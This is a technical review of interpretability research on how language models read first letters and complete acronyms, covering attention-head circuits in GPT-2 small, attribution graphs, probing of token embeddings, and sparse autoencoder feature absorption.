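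The acronym prompts vary less than this. They all have three words in the same order, after the same lead-in, and the test with synthetic words changed only what the words were made of. There seems to be no published test of the eight heads on two-letter or four-letter acronyms, or on phrases that contain a word the acronym leaves out. To write "FBI" after "Federal Bureau of Investigation", the model has to skip "of". A rule that always moves on to the next word would fail here, as would one that relies on the template's fixed positions.

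## Reading a first letter from inside a longer token

In the 800 acronym prompts, every capital is a separate token that GPT-2 small can copy. Prompts such as "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ" are harder because the third word is the single token " Amp", so the model has to get "A" from a vector that represents the whole word. García-Carrasco and colleagues used such prompts in their July 2024 paper on vulnerabilities.

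The study used words from a public list of 91,000 nouns and kept only prompts in which each word and each letter of the acronym is a single token. Every prompt includes the first two letters, and the study covers only the third. The main paper doesn't report how often GPT-2 small predicts that letter correctly, so we can't compare the result with the model's accuracy on letters that are already separate tokens.

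To find the heads involved, the researchers replaced the third word with another noun and patched each head's output in turn. Heads 10.10, 8.11 and 9.9 accounted for most of the effect. These are three of the original circuit's four letter movers, and the researchers don't single out the fourth, 11.4. The circuit's other four heads mainly carry information about the earlier words, which this experiment leaves unchanged, so we shouldn't expect patching them to have much effect.

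The words are also at different positions. If we count the BOS token as position 0, " Amp" is at position 4, where the original template has the second word's capital. It is three tokens before the prediction, while the original template's third capital is four tokens before it. So these three heads matter whether or not the tokenizer has separated the letter, and they don't depend on the exact layout of the first dataset.

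### Where the letter becomes readable

A head that only copied " Amp" would raise the score of " Amp", not "A". Some part of the model has to map the word to its first letter, and the patching experiment doesn't show which part.

The letter movers might extract the first letter themselves. Each head multiplies what it reads by a fixed OV matrix. If the vectors of all words that start with A share a component, the matrix can turn that component into a higher logit for "A", even if the words differ in other ways.

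Alternatively, earlier layers might retrieve the first letter. Eight MLPs have processed the vector at " Amp" before head 8.11 reads it, and they could have added the first letter in the same form that it has at a separate " A" token. The letter movers would then copy the letter in the same way for both kinds of word.

Patching can't distinguish between these possibilities, because replacing a head's output removes the letter in either case. García-Carrasco and colleagues report that further experiments, described in a supplement, suggest that the heads attend to the third word and copy its capital letter, but this also fits both possibilities. A more informative test would apply a head's OV matrix to the raw embedding of " Amp", then to the vector at that position after each layer, and check when "A" starts to outscore the other capitals. If "A" did so from the raw embedding, the head wouldn't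 need the MLPs to decode the letter.

### Which words the model gets wrong

García-Carrasco and colleagues also searched automatically for third words that GPT-2 small gets wrong. The search starts from a prompt that the model completes correctly. It follows the gradient of the model's error to move the third word's embedding towards a mistake, and at each step it uses the single-token noun with the nearest embedding. They repeated this until they had 1,000 errors.

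For each letter, they compared the share of these errors in which the third word starts with that letter, p_adv, with the share in the original dataset, p_orig:

Δp = (p_adv − p_orig) / p_orig

The letters A and S stood out. The researchers describe A as 6 times and S as 3 times more likely to appear among the errors than in the original data. But the formula gives a relative change, so a Δp of 6 would strictly mean that A is seven times as common, and a Δp of 3 that S is four times as common.

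These numbers may not match the error rates for each letter, because a search that follows gradients may find the same few words repeatedly. The main paper doesn't report how many different words the 1,000 errors contain. If the search picked words at random, a letter that was six times as common among the errors would have six times the average error rate.

The researchers prefer their method to testing replacements one by one because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text. That reason holds when several words can change, but here only one does. Testing every noun on a prompt would take one run per noun and give the actual error rate for each letter.

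### Logit attribution and the push towards Q

To find the heads behind these errors, García-Carrasco and colleagues used logit attribution, which takes W_U[k] · h as the direct effect of a head's output h on the logit of token k. The head's contribution to the lead of the correct letter over a wrong one is then

(W_U[correct] − W_U[wrong]) · h

For example, a head that adds 1 to the logit of "A" and 3 to the logit of "Q" reduces the lead of "A" over "Q" by 2. A head that adds 3 to both does not change the lead.

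On the errors where the correct letter was A, all three letter movers contributed negatively, 10.10 considerably more than the other two. The researchers then measured what 10.10 adds to each capital letter and found that it consistently favoured Q, both on these errors and on those where the correct letter was S.

In every error a wrong letter has the highest score, so the contributions of all components to the correct letter's lead must add up to a negative number, and some of them must be negative. The informative result is that so much of the negative contribution comes from one head, 10.10, and favours one letter, Q. To interpret this, we would also need to know what 10.10 does on words starting with A that the model gets right, and on words starting with other letters. If it favours Q there too, the bias has little to do with A or S.

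The paper doesn't explain the bias. Head 10.10 may be copying the Q from elsewhere in the prompt. In the original acronym study, this head attended strongly to the previous word, and in "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ" the previous word starts with Q. Such prompts may be common in the new dataset, because acronyms containing Q are more likely to meet the requirement that every letter is a separate token, and the researchers don't mention excluding Q this time, although they did exclude it from the 800 prompts. One way to test this is to check whether the push towards Q disappears when the prompt contains no Q. Even if it does, we would still need to explain why A and S are affected more than other letters.

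### An acronym in Anthropic's 18-layer model

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied how a small 18-layer language model at Anthropic completes an acronym. The model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The organization is fictional, so the model couldn't have memorized its acronym.

This model's tokenizer marks capitals with a "Caps Lock" token. After the bracket, the prompt contains the Caps Lock token and "n", and the completion is the single token "dag". The model has to take one letter from each of three words and produce all three in one token, whereas GPT-2 small predicts one letter at a time.

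Instead of testing whole attention heads, Ameisen and colleagues broke down the work of the MLPs into small units called features. They did this with a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to reproduce the outputs of the MLPs using only a few active features at a time. It is a relative of the sparse autoencoder, but it predicts what an MLP will write rather than rebuilding its own input. In simplified notation, it computes

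a_ℓ = JumpReLU(E_ℓ · x_ℓ)

ŷ_ℓ = Σ D_{k→ℓ} · a_k, taken over all layers k up to and including ℓ

Here x_ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, a_ℓ lists how active each feature is, and ŷ_ℓ is the estimate of the MLP's output. E and D are learned matrices, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. A feature reads from one layer but can write to that layer and all later ones.

The largest transcoder for this model has 10 million features, of which 88 are active on an average token. When the researchers replaced all the MLPs with it, the most likely next token stayed the same on only about 50% of test prompts. The test excluded tokens that the original model could predict very easily.

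To study a single prompt, they therefore corrected the transcoder's output. They added its errors back in as separate "error nodes", and kept the attention patterns and normalization factors from the original run. The result matches the original model's output exactly on that prompt. It also makes every direct effect between features linear, so the effect of feature s on a later feature t is

a_s · w(s→t)

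where w(s→t) adds up all the routes from s to t that run only through attention heads and the residual stream.

An attribution graph shows these effects as arrows between tokens, features, error nodes and possible outputs. It extends logit attribution, which measures only the last step into the output, to earlier steps.

### From three words to "DAG"

The graph contains three main paths, one for each letter. Three features respond to the word "Digital", in different cases and contexts. Ameisen and colleagues treat them as one group because all that matters here is that the word starts with D. Attention heads carry the group's output to the end of the prompt, where it activates features labelled "say D_", which favour outputs with D in the right position.

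"Analytics" activates a "say _A" feature in the same way. Features labelled "say DA_" combine the first two letters, "Group" provides the third, and a "say DAG" feature then raises the score of "dag". Each word also raises the score of "dag" through attention heads, with no further MLP in between.

Two other groups of features help the model continue the acronym. One represents being inside an acronym, and the other being inside an acronym that starts with N. The word "National" has very little effect on the output in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it mainly influences where the attention heads attend, which their method leaves out.

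### Suppressing the features

The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. For each group, they flipped the sign of every feature's activity, so that 2 became −2, and measured the effect on the other groups and the output. Suppressing the features for a word also suppressed the features for its first letter. The "say DA_" group weakened when they suppressed either "Digital" or "Analytics", as it should if it combines the two.

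The later steps have less support. Reversing "say _A" or "say DA_" had only a minor effect on the score of "dag". Ameisen and colleagues attribute this partly to the size of the groups, since "say _A" contains one feature and "say D_" contains six. When they set "say _A" to −5 times its normal value, the output changed. The feature can therefore influence the answer, but a test this extreme is weaker evidence of how much the model normally relies on it.

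The tests are also not fully independent of the graph. The researchers kept the attention patterns fixed, as they had when they built the graph, and for each group they chose the range of layers that reduced the score of "dag" the most. They acknowledge that the direct effect of one feature on another is almost certain to match the graph under these conditions. The tests are therefore mainly useful for checking whether the effect continues to later features and to the output.

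Across 20 prompts, the graphs' estimates of how much one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of removing the first feature. So the graphs are a reasonable guide to which features affect which, but their predictions become much less accurate over many layers.

### Comparison with GPT-2 small

In both models, attention heads carry information from the words to the end of the prompt, and some of their output directly raises the answer's score. This happens late in both models. GPT-2 small starts to move the letter in layer 8 of 12, and the other model's "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features are in the last five of its 18 layers.

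Anthropic's account mainly adds a set of features between the words and the output. In their acronym study, García-Carrasco and colleagues patched the MLPs of GPT-2 small and concluded that the MLPs weren't relevant, whereas in Anthropic's account MLP features collect and combine the letters.

The difference may be due to the task. GPT-2 small needs only one letter at a time, so a head can simply add to the score of "A". To favour "dag" over other tokens that contain the same letters, the model has to represent which letter goes where, and MLPs can respond to combinations in a way that a sum can't. The method also matters, because a transcoder breaks down only the MLPs, so the graph has to describe the computation in terms of MLP features. The graph also adds up the effects of all the attention heads, so we can't tell from it whether this model has a few important letter movers or many weak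 ones.

The graph shows that information travels from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the end of the prompt, but the biggest gap is that it doesn't show why the attention heads attend to these words. Ameisen and colleagues illustrate the problem with a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A graph for the next word traces "Sally" back to the earlier "Sally", but doesn't show that the model finds it by matching the two mentions of "Aunt". The GPT-2 experiments on earlier letters and attention to the BOS token tried to explain this missing part for acronyms. The two accounts cover different parts of the problem, but we can't simply combine them, because they come from different models.

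The graph also doesn't settle where the letter becomes readable. It leads from features for the whole word "Digital" straight to "say D_", with no separate feature for "starts with D" in between. The model may pick out the letter only at the end of the prompt, or the output of the "Digital" features may already contain a component that means "starts with D". Transcoders, like sparse autoencoders, can fold a general property into more specific features. Ameisen and colleagues list this fault, called feature absorption, among the limitations of their approach. The missing feature is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't represent the letter at the word itself.

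A readable graph also leaves a lot out. Ameisen and colleagues measured this on a second acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", which the model completes with "SG". Their completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes comes from features and tokens still in the graph, rather than from errors or deleted nodes. The score was 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.70 with the default of 55. The simplified diagram of "DAG" shows only selected groups of features, and the researchers deliberately didn't measure how complete such diagrams are.

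### Acronym graphs in open models

Outside researchers can now apply the method to models with public weights, using a library whose release Anthropic announced in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, used the library to reproduce two of Anthropic's other results in Gemma-2 2B, a small open model from Google. In one, the model names Austin as the capital of the state that contains Dallas. When the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and strengthened those for California, the model's most likely answer changed to Sacramento.

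Neither of these cases involves an acronym. The PyPI page for a version of the *circuit-tracer* library uses "The International Advanced Security Group (IAS" as an example prompt for Gemma-2 2B but gives no result. There seems to be no published analysis of an acronym graph in an open model.

GPT-2 small would be the most useful model to try. The interpretability company Goodfire has trained cross-layer transcoders for it on 100 million tokens of web text and used them to re-examine the greater-than task. It found some differences from the circuit that Michael Hanna and colleagues described in 2023, but these differences may partly reflect how transcoders divide up the computation. A graph for "The Slam Quick Amp (SQ" could show whether any feature for the letter A is active at " Amp", or only at the end of the prompt.

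To learn how GPT-2 small reads first letters, though, researchers would have to compare attribution graphs for many words, including words that share a first letter but little else. In their section of a multi-group report introduced by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath, Michael Hanna, Owen Lewis and Emmanuel Ameisen describe these graphs as "execution traces", which show what happened on one prompt but don't directly reveal a general algorithm. The graphs may also be too incomplete to use, because error nodes often block the important paths. An extension covers attention, but Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen say nobody had reproduced it on open models when they wrote.

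## How the first letter comes to be stored in a token

A token's embedding starts out as random numbers, and training changes it only in ways that help the model predict text. So if the embedding of " Amp" already indicates that the word starts with A, training must have put that information there, either because spelling is useful for prediction or because it comes along with other information that is.

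### Spelling a token from its embedding

Itzhak and Levy (2021), in *Models In a Spelling Bee*, measured how much information about spelling token embeddings contain. They trained a probe called SpellingBee, a character-level language model that takes a token's embedding as its first input instead of a character. Given the embedding of "cats", for example, it has to produce "c", "a", "t" and "s" in order. The researchers kept the embeddings fixed, trained the probe on 32,000 tokens from a model's vocabulary and tested it on 1,000 others, repeating this with ten different splits.

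With the embeddings of GPT-2 Medium, SpellingBee spelled 32.9% of the unseen tokens perfectly. As a control, Itzhak and Levy trained the same probe on random vectors, and it spelled none of the tokens correctly.

Part of this success comes from related words. A probe trained on "dog" can predict the spelling of "dogs" if the two embeddings are similar. The researchers therefore removed each test token's 20 nearest neighbours from the training data, along with every other form of the same word. The score for GPT-2 Medium fell by half, to 16.5%, still far above the control. These scores count only spellings with every letter right, so they don't show how often the probe got the first letter right.

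Kaushal and Mahowald (2022), in *What do tokens know about their characters*, trained probes on an easier task, telling whether a token contains a given letter. The probes were 26 small nonlinear networks, one for each letter. Half of each network's examples contained its letter, and all forms of a word were kept together in either the training data or the test data. The control again used random embeddings.

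They scored the probes with F1, a measure that penalizes both missed letters and false alarms. Random guessing would score about 50. For GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, they report an average F1 of 93.7, against 48.4 for the control.

The 93.7 is probably too high. Kaushal and Mahowald also report that the vowels U, A, O and E score between 83 and 86, so the other 22 letters would have to average more than 95 to bring the overall average to 93.7. Sato and Sasano (2026), in *How Do Language Models Acquire Character-Level Information?*, concluded from the chart of individual letters that 93.7 is the score for Z alone. When they repeated the test on all the letters, GPT-J's accuracy was 88.0%. Long tokens are more likely to contain any given letter, so a probe can use length as a clue. When Sato and Sasano matched the lengths of the tokens with and without the letter, GPT-J's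 accuracy fell to 84.0%, and GPT-2 scored 75.5%. GPT-J's 84% is still well above chance, which supports the original conclusion, but the embeddings contain less information about letters than a score of 93.7 would indicate.

Kaushal and Mahowald also checked whether a letter's position affects detection. Their GPT-J probes detected 95.2% of letters in first position and 94.5% of letters in second position. These results show that the probes can detect a letter in first position, but not that they can identify it as the first. "Amp" and "map" contain the same three letters, so a perfect set of these probes would give identical outputs for both.

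### What could teach a model the first letter

Kaushal and Mahowald considered several ways a model could learn letters from ordinary text. One is alphabetical lists, which put words with the same first letter next to each other. If lists were the main source, first letters should be much easier to detect than later ones, but the difference was less than one percentage point. This is only weak evidence against lists, because the probes didn't have to identify the first letter.

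Text also occasionally spells a word out, as in "t h e". Common words should be spelled out most often, but the probes did, if anything, slightly better on rare tokens.

Grammar is another possible source of information about a token's letters. About 85% of English adverbs contain a Y, compared with 12% of all words, so a model that recognizes an adverb can guess that it has a Y. To test this, Kaushal and Mahowald gave the probes only a token's likely part of speech and whether it was a name. The probes' average F1 was 61.2, compared with 49.7 for a control, and they did best on S, Y and E. Grammar therefore explains some of what the probes detect, but English mostly marks grammar at the end of a word, so it can't reveal much about the first letter.

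Their last proposal is the most relevant to acronyms. Like "Ralph", the word "dictionary" is one token in GPT-2's tokenizer, which GPT-J also uses, when it has a space in front, and two tokens, "d" and "ictionary", when it doesn't. The plural and common misspellings add more combinations of tokens. Kaushal and Mahowald estimated that a long word like this one, with all its variants, is tokenized in more than 200 different ways in a large sample of training text.

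All these sequences mean nearly the same thing and occur in similar contexts. When the next word is "dictionary", the model sometimes has to predict " dictionary" and sometimes "d". It could learn each case separately, but learning that " dictionary" starts with a D would cover many of them at once.

Kaushal and Mahowald tested this on simple word vectors trained with a method called CBOW, not on a full language model. They used GPT-J's tokenizer but split a random share of the words in some other valid way, so that "schematics" might become "schema" and "tics". With no random splits, the letter probes scored 63.2. With 5% of words split at random, they scored 66.0, a gain of under three points that was consistent across repeated runs. With 50%, they scored only 62.3. The researchers suggest that too much variation leaves too few examples of each token in a small body of text. In *StochasTok*,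 Sims, Foster and colleagues (2025) applied a similar idea to language models. They randomly split tokens into pairs of smaller ones during training, and report that the models learn more about what is inside a token.

Sato and Sasano trained language models from scratch on normal and altered text. Their main model has the same number of layers and the same vector size as GPT-2 small. When it was trained on normal web text, letter probes on its embeddings were right 66.7% of the time. They then replaced each vocabulary item in the text with a fixed random string, so that "she" might always become "wij". This leaves the sentences otherwise intact but breaks any link between how a word looks and what it means. When the model was trained on this text, the probes' accuracy fell to 53.8%.

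Much of the letter information therefore depends on similar words having similar spellings, and this could well include the first letter. "Dream", "dreams" and "dreaming" are close in meaning and all start with D, because English usually changes the end of a word. Some otherwise unrelated words also have similar beginnings and meanings, such as "slip", "slide" and "slope". For a model trained on whole words, Sato and Sasano split the data so that the probes' training and test words never had the same letter before the target letter. Accuracy dropped from 61.2% to 57.3%, which suggests that the probes had been using groups of similar words.

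Tokenization alone also gives a model some information about the letters in a token. Sato and Sasano trained a model on text in which every letter was random, so that words had no meaning and no regular spelling. They used an artificial tokenizer whose vocabulary contains every string of one to three letters. The probes still reached 62.4% accuracy, because the order in which a tokenizer merges letters affects which tokens can be neighbours. Shuffling the tokens to remove this pattern lowered accuracy to 50.1%.

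However, the model learned nothing about the first letter of a word from this source. For tokens with a space in front, accuracy was 90.6% when the target letter was third but 49.8% when it was first. This is probably because the tokenizer always joins the space to the first letter before doing anything else, whichever letter it is, so the first letter doesn't affect where the word splits. In GPT-2's tokenizer, the priority of that merge depends on how common the letter is, so the first letter could affect the split.

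A further experiment used normal English but cut every word into three-letter pieces, so that " enterprise" became " ent", "erp", "ris" and "e". Probes on the pieces inside words were 80.3% accurate, because English spelling restricts which letters can follow others. Probes on the pieces that begin a word were at chance (50.1%). With an ordinary byte-pair tokenizer, probes on short tokens that begin a word were 75.3% accurate. Sato and Sasano attribute the 25-point difference to the tokenizer's merge rules.

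That conclusion seems premature, because the two tokenizers differ in other ways. The three-letter tokenizer always starts "dictionary" and "dictionaries" with the same " dic", so the model doesn't have to reconcile different splits. Its " cat" can begin "cat", "catch" or "category", whereas a byte-pair tokenizer usually gives such common words their own tokens, each with its own meaning. Either difference could account for part of the 25 points.

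None of these studies isolates how a model learns the first letter of a whole-word token. The best candidates are varied tokenization and families of related words. Acronyms in the training text may also contribute, since information about the first letter of " Amp" directly helps a model predict "A" after "(SQ", but none of the studies tests this.

### A direction for each first letter in GPT-J

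Watkins and Bloom, in *Linear encoding of character-level information in GPT-J*, studied first letters specifically and tested whether the model uses information about them. They started by repeating Kaushal and Mahowald's test with linear probes, which did nearly as well as the nonlinear ones. But GPT-J itself could hardly do the task. When they asked it whether a word contains a certain letter, it tended to answer yes to everything.

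GPT-J was much better at first letters. The researchers gave it two examples, stating that " heaven" begins with "H" and " same" begins with "S", and then the start of a similar sentence about another token to complete. It gave the right letter for about 96.7% of tokens.

Watkins and Bloom also trained 26 linear probes on the embeddings, one for each first letter. Each probe's weight vector defines a direction in embedding space. To predict a token's first letter, they picked the probe whose direction was closest to that of the token's embedding. This method was right for 98.7% of the 46,893 tokens that consist only of letters. Those tokens apparently include the ones they trained the probes on, so accuracy on new tokens may be lower.

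Next, they edited the embedding x of a token before GPT-J processed it:

x′ = x − k · ((x · w) / (w · w)) · w

Here w is the probe vector for the token's own first letter. Setting k = 1 removes the embedding's component along w, k = 2 reverses it, and larger values push the embedding further in the opposite direction. In a separate test, they added a small multiple of another letter's probe vector without removing the original letter's component.

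| Edit to the embedding | What GPT-J wrote |
| --- | --- |
| None | Right first letter for 96.7% of tokens |
| Remove the letter's direction (k = 1) | Right first letter for 94.5% |
| Reverse it (k = 2) | Right first letter for 74.8% |
| Add another letter's direction | The added letter in 94% of trials, or 98% with all probe vectors scaled to the same length |

Removing the direction barely reduced GPT-J's accuracy. Watkins and Bloom partly explain this by noting that a typical embedding points slightly towards the probe for its own first letter and slightly away from most of the others. After the edit, the right letter's similarity is zero, but the others are often still negative, so the right letter still has the highest similarity. This was true for 74.4% of tokens, but GPT-J gave the right letter for 94.5%, so it must also have other ways to get the letter. For some tokens, such as "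 contact", it still wrote the right letter at k = 29.

As the researchers increased k, they recorded the first wrong letter that GPT-J gave for each token. It was the word's second letter in 42% of cases, its third in 24%, and a letter not in the word in only 14%. If the edits had simply broken the embedding, we would expect more random letters.

GPT-J could also often still define the word. At k = 2, it wrote that " hatred" begins with "A" but still defined the word as a strong feeling of dislike, as it did at k = 10. Beyond about k = 20, the definitions got worse, and at k = 100 they were nonsense. Adding another letter's direction has a similar limit. Half the usual amount almost never changed the letter, while double the amount always did but often ruined the definition.

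These experiments are better evidence than a probe alone because they show that GPT-J responds to these directions when it retrieves a first letter. Adding the direction for S makes it write "S". They also show that the letter is available in the embedding, before any layer has processed the token. If GPT-2 small is similar, its letter mover heads could read the "A" of " Amp" without earlier MLPs decoding it. But GPT-2 small may differ, since GPT-J is about 50 times larger and GPT-2's embeddings did worse in Sato and Sasano's test.

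### Letters beyond the first

Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Spelling-out is not Straightforward*, seem to contradict this. They studied four models with about 7 billion parameters each, using tokens that begin a word and consist of at least five lowercase letters. After a few examples, all four models wrote the first letter correctly more than 94% of the time. The models did worse on each later letter. Llama 3 8B spelled 94.4% of tokens without a mistake, but Amber, the weakest model, spelled only 58.9% correctly.

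The researchers then trained nonlinear probes to predict each letter from the token's embedding. For Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B, the probes correctly identified the first letter of over 80% of unseen tokens, and their accuracy fell steadily for later positions. The probes were much less accurate for Amber, even on the first letter. Hiraoka and Inui put these results under the heading "Embeddings do not Know Characters", which is too strong for the first letter in three of the four models.

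They next applied the probes to the output of every layer, at the position just before the letter the model has to write. In each model, accuracy for the second to fifth letters rose sharply at one layer, which they call the "breakthrough". In Llama 3 8B, this layer is a little less than halfway through the model. In three of the four models, it is also the layer that attends most to the word being spelled.

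Hiraoka and Inui take this to mean that the later layers reconstruct the spelling. The match with attention suggests a possible simpler explanation for part of the effect. Attention heads, like the letter movers in GPT-2 small, may be moving information from the word to the position where the model uses it. A probe at that position would then suddenly become more accurate, even if the letter had been readable at the word itself all along.

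The apparent conflict with Watkins and Bloom is in a footnote. Hiraoka and Inui explain that they chose nonlinear probes because a linear one "was incapable of extracting character-level information from embeddings". Yet linear probes had identified 98.7% of first letters in GPT-J. Several differences could explain this:

- **Letter position.** The footnote gives no scores and doesn't specify which letters the linear probe failed on. If it failed mainly on the second to fifth, there is no conflict, because the 98.7% is for first letters only.
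- **Choice of tokens.** Watkins and Bloom included short tokens, capitalized ones and ones without a space, so their probes could train on "peace" and "Peace" as well as " peace". Hiraoka and Inui's selection excludes such near-copies. SpellingBee lost half its score when Itzhak and Levy removed similar tokens, and Sato and Sasano found that letters are easier to read from short tokens.
- **Testing.** Hiraoka and Inui tested their probes on tokens left out of training, which Watkins and Bloom apparently didn't.
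- **Model.** Amber shows that models of similar size can differ a lot in what their embeddings contain.

Linear probes also work on newer models. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) used them to read how many times a letter occurs in a token. In the early layers of Qwen2.5 3B, a smaller relative of one of Hiraoka and Inui's models, the probes were over 90% accurate on unseen tokens. Other researchers have trained linear first-letter probes on Gemma models to test sparse autoencoders. Most of these models therefore probably encode the first letter largely linearly and later letters less so, and 98.7% is probably an optimistic figure. Training a linear first-letter probe on Hiraoka and Inui's tokens would check this directly.

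Datta and colleagues also found a clear case in which models contain information but don't use it well. When they asked the models to count how often a letter appears in a word, with one, two and three equally common as correct answers, accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing. Qwen2.5 3B nearly always answered "1". But a probe could often read the right count from the vector at the end of the word. For first letters, by contrast, GPT-J's answers were nearly as accurate as the probes.

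### Adding the spelling to the embedding

Itzhak and Levy (2021) tested whether it helps to give a language model spelling information at the start of training, instead of leaving it to work out spelling indirectly. They trained a set of embeddings to encode spelling, until a probe could spell 93.5% of unseen tokens from them, and then trained RoBERTa-Large starting from these embeddings. After the first 1,000 training steps, its validation loss never differed by more than 0.01 from that of a model with the usual initial embeddings. They concluded that a model can quickly learn the spelling it needs by itself.

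Rabe, Clymo and Dong (2026), in *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling*, instead made spelling a permanent part of the model. Their method gives each of the 256 possible bytes a vector of its own. (An English letter is one byte.) The embedding of a token t is then the average of its usual vector and a vector built from its bytes:

e(t) = ½ · (e_tok(t) + (1/α) · Σ R_i · e_byte(b_i)), taken over the first 16 bytes

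The rotation R_i marks the byte's position within the token, and α keeps the two halves about the same size. All tokens that start with S therefore share a component from the beginning of training, so the model no longer has to learn it.

The researchers trained models of several sizes, up to about 800 million parameters, with and without this change. The change lowered the largest model's loss from 2.912 to 2.897. Across sizes, they estimate that it is worth about 8% of the training compute. It also raised the largest model's score on counting letters from 12.6% to 27.4%, and on naming the letter in a given position from 10.3% to 16.2%. Neither version could write a word backwards.

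The improvement in loss may have little to do with spelling, however. When Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of another random token, the loss was 2.901, which kept almost three quarters of the improvement. When they provided only the correct first letter, the loss was 2.907, which kept a third. The letter tasks are better evidence that the model uses the spelling, although 27.4% is still poor.

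These results can also be partly reconciled with those of Itzhak and Levy. The gain of 0.015 is only slightly larger than the 0.01 that they treated as no difference, though the two losses measure different prediction tasks. Training could also overwrite the spelling in RoBERTa-Large, whereas the new method adds it again every time the model processes a token.

### Letter tasks in recent models

Larger models are much better at letter tasks, but not uniformly. *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025) tested models on counting letters and finding their positions. Average accuracy was 50.3%, and the best model, GPT-4o, reached 70.7%. Most models were less accurate at finding positions than at counting.

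Models that reason in writing before they answer can avoid much of the difficulty by first spelling the word out, so that each letter becomes a separate token. *SubTokenTest* (Hou, Hu and Zhang, 2026) includes a task in which the model turns a text into a log of the keystrokes needed to type it. GPT-5 got 99% of these exactly right, and the older GPT-4, which doesn't reason first, got 90%. In the reverse task, working out the final text from a log that includes backspaces, GPT-5 scored 100% and GPT-4 scored zero. Across the two tasks, GPT-5 used about 1,000 tokens per answer, compared with 22 for GPT-4.

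Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, but models of its generation still made mistakes about the letters in words. In November 2025, Rabe and colleagues needed only a few attempts to find variations on "How many Rs are in strawberry?" that ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 got wrong.

Small models do far worse on these benchmarks, but they may still be able to retrieve a first letter. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5 7B produced only 2% of the typing logs correctly, yet the base model wrote over 94% of first letters correctly in Hiraoka and Inui's test.

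## Why sparse autoencoders lose first-letter features

Watkins and Bloom could find directions for first letters in GPT-J because they had labels to train their probes on. Nobody has a complete list of the concepts a language model represents, let alone labelled examples of each. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to find directions for these concepts from the model's vectors alone.

In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) tested how well sparse autoencoders (SAEs) capture first letters. They found units that seem to detect words starting with a given letter but stay inactive on some ordinary words that start with it. They call this "feature absorption", and it results from the loss that SAEs minimize in training.

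### How a sparse autoencoder works

The method assumes that each of a model's vectors is roughly a sum of a few directions, one for each concept that applies. The vector for " short" might combine a direction for small size, one for adjectives and one for words that start with S. A model may have many more concepts than its vectors have numbers, so the directions have to overlap. But only a few concepts apply to any one token, which makes it possible to tell their directions apart.

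An SAE has two parts. The encoder turns a vector x into a much longer list f, with one number for each latent:

f = ReLU(W_enc · x + b_enc)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a latent is either inactive or active to some positive degree. The decoder then rebuilds the vector from the active latents:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ fᵢ · dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction that latent i adds to the reconstruction when it is active, and it is one column of the decoder's weight matrix. The encoder determines when the latent is active, using a separate set of weights, so the latent can be inactive on an input that contains dᵢ or active on one that doesn't.

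Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs of this kind on a one-layer language model, with up to 256 latents for each of the 512 neurons they were studying. Their loss has two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · Σ |fᵢ|

The first term measures how badly the SAE rebuilds the vector. The second, called the L1 penalty, adds up the activity of all the latents, and λ sets its weight. Every dᵢ has length 1. Otherwise, training could halve every fᵢ and double every dᵢ, which would halve the penalty without changing x̂.

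Neither term measures whether a latent means anything to a person. Researchers hope that sparsity will make latents meaningful, because representing a vector should take the least latent activity when each latent matches one of the model's real concepts, but absorption is an exception.

Chanin and colleagues tested SAEs that Google DeepMind had already trained on its Gemma 2 models. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how these SAEs replace the original design's ReLU with JumpReLU, which has a separate threshold for each latent. Their penalty also counts the active latents instead of adding up their activity, so a latent adds the same amount to the penalty whether it is barely active or very active. The average number of active latents per token, called L0, is the usual measure of sparsity. A low L0 means a sparse SAE.

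The collection includes residual stream SAEs for the 26 layers of Gemma-2 2B, with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and several levels of sparsity. Chanin and colleagues tested more than 200 of these SAEs.

### Why first letters make a good test

Researchers often interpret a latent by reading the passages where it is most active. This method can't reveal words on which the latent should be active but isn't. If the top examples are all words that start with S, "starts with S" seems a reasonable label, even if the latent is inactive on some other S words.

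To find the tokens a feature misses, researchers need to know which tokens it should fire on. They can check this from the spelling when the feature represents a first letter, but people would disagree about many cases of a concept such as deception.

Two measures then describe a latent. Precision is the share of its active tokens that really start with the letter, and recall is the share of tokens starting with the letter on which it is active. Suppose 1,000 tokens start with S, and a latent is active on 800 tokens, of which 760 start with S. Its precision is 95% and its recall is 76%. F1 combines the two:

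F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

In this example it is about 0.84, and a perfect latent would score 1.

A linear probe is the baseline for judging the latent. If the probe classifies " short" as an S word from the same vector on which the latent is inactive, then the vector contained the first-letter information and the latent failed to detect it.

The prompts in the study follow the template "{token} has the first letter:". Each one starts with a few completed examples, such as " tartan" with "T" and " mirth" with "M", and ends with one for the model to complete. If the last word is " dog", the correct answer is " D". Gemma-2 2B does this well for tokens of any length, although it gets worse at spelling whole tokens as they get longer. Both the probes and the SAEs take the residual stream at " dog" as input, before the words "has the first letter:". Chanin and colleagues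 trained the probes on 80% of the tokens and used the other 20% for all their tests.

### No SAE matched the probe

For each letter, the researchers picked the latent whose encoder direction was most similar to the probe's direction. There were usually one or two clear candidates, and another selection method gave nearly the same results.

On average across letters, no SAE reached the probe's F1. Sparser SAEs tended to have latents with high precision but low recall, and less sparse ones had the opposite problem. The best average F1 came at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and about 50 to 100 in the second half. The best L0 varied by letter, and the sparsest SAEs did best on Z, for example.

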